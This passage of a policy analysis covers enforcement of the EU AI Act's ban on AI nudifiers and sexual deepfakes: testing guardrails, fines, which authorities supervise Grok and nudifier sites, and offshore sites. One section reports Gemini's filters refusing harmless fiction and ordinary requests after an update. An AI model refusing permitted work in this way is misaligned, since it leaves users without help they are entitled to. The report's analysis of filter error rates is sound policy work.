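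Much of the testing doesn't require anyone to produce illegal material. A company can check whether its guardrail stops a request before the image model runs, and whether its classifier correctly judges the age of people in ordinary photographs. But these tests check each part separately, so they can miss failures that occur only when the parts work together. Only a full test would show whether the model could make the material if every other safeguard failed. The most sensible arrangement would be for each country to authorise a few organisations to run full tests under strict conditions, and for companies to use those organisations.

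Testing with images of adults is easier but still awkward. Reporters at Indicator used an invented face to avoid undressing a real woman without her consent. But the ban on intimate material protects only identifiable people, so their results can't prove that a site would do the same to a real photograph, even if nobody seriously doubts it. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full insight into how the sites process uploads, or creating a legal "safe harbor" for tests with real photographs donated for the purpose. Only adults could volunteer their photographs, so the safe harbor would not help with tests for child sexual abuse material.

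### Lawful pictures that filters block

The threat of fines encourages providers to block lawful nudity as well, and the ban does not require anyone to offer it. However, Recital 12 allows medical images such as mammograms, and it lets doctors use intimate images of a patient who cannot consent, for example in an emergency.

Filters can block many lawful pictures even when they are quite accurate, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that a service receives a million requests a day and that 1% of them, or 10,000, are forbidden. Its filter correctly stops 99% of these and wrongly stops 1% of the rest:

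10,000 × 0.99 = 9,900 forbidden requests stopped

990,000 × 0.01 = 9,900 lawful requests stopped

Half the people whose requests the filter blocks have done nothing wrong. If the company makes the filter stricter to catch some of the 100 forbidden requests it misses, it will probably block more lawful ones.

This may be happening at Google. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), an anonymous blog post, collected complaints that an update to the Gemini app in late August had made it refuse ordinary fiction and a question about converting a document. The app's rating on Google's store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed. The post also cites a tester's claim that the filters blocked harmless creative work while missing explicit images, but the tester published it on 9 August, before the update. Complaints and star ratings are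 poor evidence of how often a filter errs, and the post does not connect the update with the EU's ban.

Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid nudity. OpenAI's rules already exclude erotic content except in some educational, historical, artistic and news contexts. It also postponed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT in early spring, months before the ban became law. An artist who can't get a lawful nude from ChatGPT in 2027 may therefore be blocked by OpenAI's own policy rather than by the AI Act.

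## Who enforces the ban, and with what penalties

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the ban against Grok, and national authorities enforce it against most nudifier sites. The AI Office already has detailed powers, and the company behind Grok does business in Europe. Many national authorities got their powers late, and the sites they supervise are often anonymous or based abroad.

### Who supervises which tool

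The European Union's amending regulation kept the Commission's plan for Article 75 of the AI Act. The AI Office alone supervises AI systems built into a very large online platform or search engine, and those developed by the same company or corporate group as the general-purpose model they run on. The few exceptions, such as AI for courts, police and critical infrastructure, have little to do with image tools.

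| Tool or user | Who enforces the ban | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grok on X | AI Office | X is a very large online platform |
| Grok's website and app | AI Office | xAI also makes the model |
| ChatGPT and Gemini | AI Office | OpenAI and Google also make the models |
| A nudifier site running somebody else's open-weight model | National authority | The site and the model come from different companies |
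| An app that pays to use xAI's model | National authority | The same |
| An advertising agency that makes a fake nude with Grok | National authority | The agency is an outside deployer |

The rule in the second row closes a gap in the DSA, which may not apply to Grok's website and app. xAI could still argue that its image generator is too specialised to count as a general-purpose model. If it won, national authorities would supervise the website and app, while the AI Office would continue to supervise Grok on X.

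The words "corporate group" also matter, because without them a company could have one subsidiary make the model and another offer the app. Kitson calls national authorities the "primary enforcers" of the ban. They are responsible for enforcing it against most nudifier apps, but not against Grok.

### How a case against Grok would run

The AI Office can act on its own suspicion, on a complaint or at the request of a national authority. An authority that makes a request must name the company, describe the facts and give good reasons for suspecting a breach. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will use its powers and, if not, why.

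Anyone can complain in any official EU language through a form described on the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*. Complainants must identify themselves, state the country where the incident happened and describe it in detail. The AI Office treats complaints confidentially, but a woman who has just found a fake nude of herself may still not want to give her name. A separate whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to an AI company. xAI's engineers, who probably know more about Grok's filters than any victim does, could use it.

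The AI Office would probably begin by asking for information, which it can do before it opens a formal investigation. It can send a simple request, which the company may decline to answer, or adopt a decision that requires the company to answer. A misleading reply to either can lead to a fine. The AI Office can also order a company to keep documents, give access to its AI system and explain how it works.

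If that isn't enough, officials can inspect the company's premises, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a warrant, a judge checks that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot review whether it is necessary. Inspectors can enter only premises in the EU. X has an office in Dublin, but xAI developed Grok in the United States, so access to the system itself is likely to be more useful than a search.

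Before finding a breach, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings and explain the remedies it is considering. The company can defend itself and see the file, except for confidential and internal documents. It can also offer commitments; xAI, for example, might promise to block all undressing of uploaded photographs and to send the AI Office regular test results. The AI Office could make that promise binding and close the case, but could reopen it if xAI broke the promise or had supplied false information.

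Commitments could protect people much sooner than a contested decision. But the case would then end without a ruling on whether Grok's earlier safeguards were adequate, and other companies would learn less about what the law requires.

If the company doesn't offer acceptable commitments, the AI Office can issue a decision finding a breach, ordering the company to correct it within a reasonable period and imposing a fine. It can also take the system off the market after notifying the national authorities concerned. It must publish the decision and name the company. It can recover the full cost of its work from a company that broke the rules. The company can challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

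Articles 75a to 75d, which contain this procedure, set no deadline for finishing an investigation, but the AI Office must impose any fine within five years of the breach or, if the breach continues, within five years of the day it stops. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission published draft rules in October under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five years, up to a maximum of ten. The Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of 2026. The draft would also let companies see the evidence only through outside advisers, which may lead to early disputes about the right to a defence.

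The amending regulation requires the Commission to give the AI Office "adequate" resources, but leaves the amount to the normal budget. The Commission originally estimated that the AI Office would need 53 posts for all its new tasks, but that was before the ban was added.

### Two cases about the same chatbot

The Commission is already investigating X over Grok under the DSA, and a case under the ban would add a second investigation. For AI systems inside a very large platform, recital 32 of the amending regulation treats the platform's DSA risk reports and audits as the "first point of entry" for assessment. That suits a platform that has assessed its chatbot, but X's three published reports do not mention Grok. The AI Office would therefore have to do its own investigation, which the recital allows.

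Under the same recital, the Commission may use information from a DSA case in an AI Act case, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. X has little reason to agree, so the AI Office would probably have to request the same documents again. The DSA order requiring X to keep its records on Grok expires at the end of 2026, but the AI Office can issue its own. Both teams can use evidence from journalists and researchers.

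The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offence, and large administrative fines can count as punishment. But in a 2022 judgment about the Belgian postal company bpost, the Court of Justice accepted that two authorities may pursue the same conduct under two laws with different aims, if the overlap is predictable, the authorities coordinate, and the combined penalties are proportionate. Under Recital 32, authorities should similarly take into account any final fine for the same conduct.

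There is no conflict over Grok's images of January 2026, because the ban did not yet apply. A fine for X's failure to assess Grok's risks before launch would also punish different conduct from offering a badly protected tool after 2 December. The fines would overlap if the Commission fined X under the DSA for failing to reduce Grok's risks in 2027, and then fined the same group under the AI Act for Grok's inadequate filters in the same months. The Commission could probably still impose both fines, but it would have to make the second one smaller.

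The same rule limits national prosecutions for conduct that the ban also covers.

### What a breach can cost

The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

€35 million ÷ 0.07 = €500 million

Above that figure, the percentage sets the limit. Jarovsky explains that for small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies instead. These are companies with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The table compares the resulting limit with 6% of turnover, the maximum fine under the DSA for companies it covers.

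| Company | Turnover | Maximum under the ban | 6% of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | €2 million | €140,000 | €120,000 |
| Medium-sized | €40 million | €2.8 million | €2.4 million |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €35 million | €6 million |
| Large | €500 million | €35 million | €30 million |
| Large | €10 billion | €700 million | €600 million |

The third row covers "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the medium-sized category but are still fairly small. The omnibus gave them the lower amount for most breaches of the AI Act but, oddly, not for prohibited practices. A company with a turnover of €48 million and 249 staff could be fined at most €3.36 million for breaking the ban. If it grew to 260 staff and became a small mid-cap, the maximum would rise to €35 million, or 73% of its turnover. Fines must be proportionate, so an authority is unlikely to go that far, but the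 possibility could worry a company that makes photo-editing software.

A small operator of nudifier sites with an annual turnover of €2 million risks a fine of at most €140,000, perhaps less than it earns in a month. The maximum would normally be calculated from a group's combined turnover, which matters for the company behind ClothOff and its ten or more similar services. Even so, an order to stop threatens such a business much more than the fine does.

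The maximum fine for Grok could be based on the turnover of the whole group, including SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses, if the AI Office treats the group as one undertaking, as EU competition law generally does. The difference between the AI Act's 7% cap and the DSA's 6% cap would then matter less than how close to the maximum the Commission is willing to go. Its DSA fines of €120 million on X in 2025 and €200 million on Temu suggest that it may stay well below the maximum.

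The lesser penalties are also substantial. Ignoring an order or breaking a binding commitment can cost up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and giving the AI Office misleading information up to €7.5 million or 1%. To make a company obey, the AI Office can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that comes to:

€10 billion ÷ 365 × 0.05 ≈ €1.37 million a day

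A fine that grows until a company fixes its filters may well be the most useful penalty against one that keeps promising to do so.

Careless drafting leaves the maximum fine for breaking the ban open to dispute. Article 75c lets the AI Office impose the 3% fine for breaches of "any applicable provision" of the AI Act. Read literally, that includes the ban, so xAI could argue that its fine is capped at 3%. The better reading is that the clause covers duties for which the Act had set no fine, since the same article also refers to the 7% rule. The European Commission gives 7% as the maximum without distinguishing between the AI Office and national authorities.

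### How ready the national authorities were

Member states were supposed to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. Soares reported that only eight of the 27 had done so when Parliament approved the ban in June 2026, and that some of those eight could not yet act. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority said that "until national laws are voted, we are not competent to enforce the AI Act". Her authority could use data protection law against a nudifier in the meantime. She named Italy and Denmark as two of the few countries that had passed the necessary laws.

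The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, an undated list of national contact points, also has eight names. The names for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were still awaiting final national approval. Denmark's entry is blank, although Soares reports that the country had already passed its law. The list is evidently out of date, so it isn't a reliable count of the countries that were ready in December.

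The best later evidence is the letter in late November in which 81 MEPs named Belgium, Austria and Croatia as still lacking a proper framework. If those were the only three, the number of countries with a framework had risen from eight or fewer in June to 24. That probably overstates readiness, since a country can pass a law and name an authority without hiring anyone who can test an image generator.

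The ban applies directly throughout the EU, so nudifiers are illegal even in a country that has not named an authority to enforce it. The Commission says that people can also enforce the ban in court, but a court case costs money, and the AI Act itself gives victims no right to compensation. A country without a contact point has no regular way to send the AI Office a formal request about Grok. The Commission can take a member state to court for failing to name an authority, but such a case usually takes longer than setting one up.

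The AI Act lets one prepared authority help the others. When a national authority restricts a system that breaks Article 5, it notifies the other member states and the Commission. If none objects within 30 days, every country must take appropriate measures too. Italy, whose data protection regulator had to limit its 2025 order against ClothOff to Italian users, could use this procedure to start action across the EU. The procedure would work badly in countries that have nobody to carry out the measures.

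### Anonymous and offshore sites

Most of the harm occurs on small sites, many of them offshore, according to Shultz and colleagues. An authority may not know who owns such a site. If it does know, it can fine a company in the British Virgin Islands, but it will struggle to collect the money unless the company has assets in Europe.

Authorities can act against the website instead. Under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, they can demand the removal of content about a dangerous product. If the operator refuses, they can have internet companies restrict access to the site. They may do this only if the risk is serious and nothing else would work. The second condition is easy to meet when an anonymous operator ignores letters, and the omnibus describes the risk from nudifiers as "severe". Blocking is imperfect because users can get round it and an operator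 can move to a new address within hours.

Private companies control several other things that a nudifier needs:

- App stores can remove its mobile version, though not its website.
- Search engines can stop listing it, so that people need to know its address already.
- Payment firms can refuse its customers' money. This would hurt a site like ClothOff, though some customers would switch to cryptocurrency.
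- Hosting companies can take it offline until it finds another host.
- Domain registrars can cancel its address, and the operator can register a similar one.

Losing an essential supplier can close a site permanently. MrDeepFakes had survived years of publicity and criticism, but it shut down in May 2025 with a notice that a critical service provider had withdrawn and that the site had lost data.

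The ban does not generally make app stores, payment providers, hosts and registrars liable, because they neither provide the AI system nor use it. The DSA can require the largest app stores and search engines to reduce the risk, but its rules for very large platforms do not cover banks or registrars. Shultz and colleagues therefore want all these suppliers to have a legal duty to check whom they serve. They suggest putting this duty in the planned Digital Fairness Act, together with liability for failing to prevent abuse.

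This would probably achieve more against offshore sites than a larger fine, since a payment company with a European licence can't disappear. But private companies would have to judge which customers are breaking the law, and a cautious bank might drop lawful erotic artists and sex workers along with the nudifiers. A duty to act only once an authority had identified a site would reduce that risk but be slower.

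Their simpler proposal is that search engines would have to automatically remove every result for a domain once authorities have seized it. Shultz and colleagues found that the names of 26 MEPs still led to search records from domains that had been taken down. Even if a woman has had the picture removed, anyone who looks up her name can still see that it existed.

### The first days of the ban

The Commission's first step, on 2 December, was to send Apple, Google and Meta requests for information under the DSA rather than the AI Act. Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission asked whether the companies had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and how they stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. The Commission has not accused the companies of breaking the law.

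The Commission did not send questions to payment firms, hosts or registrars, and its announcement mentions no AI Act investigation of Grok or any other tool. Of providers that fall short, Virkkunen said only that the Commission "will not hesitate to hold them to account".

The AI Office could not have imposed an AI Act fine in the first week, because its own procedure requires preliminary findings and a chance to reply, but it could have sent xAI an information request on the first day. The Commission may prefer to finish its guidelines first, because xAI could otherwise complain that nobody had told it what "adequate" means, though the AI Office does not have to wait for the final version.
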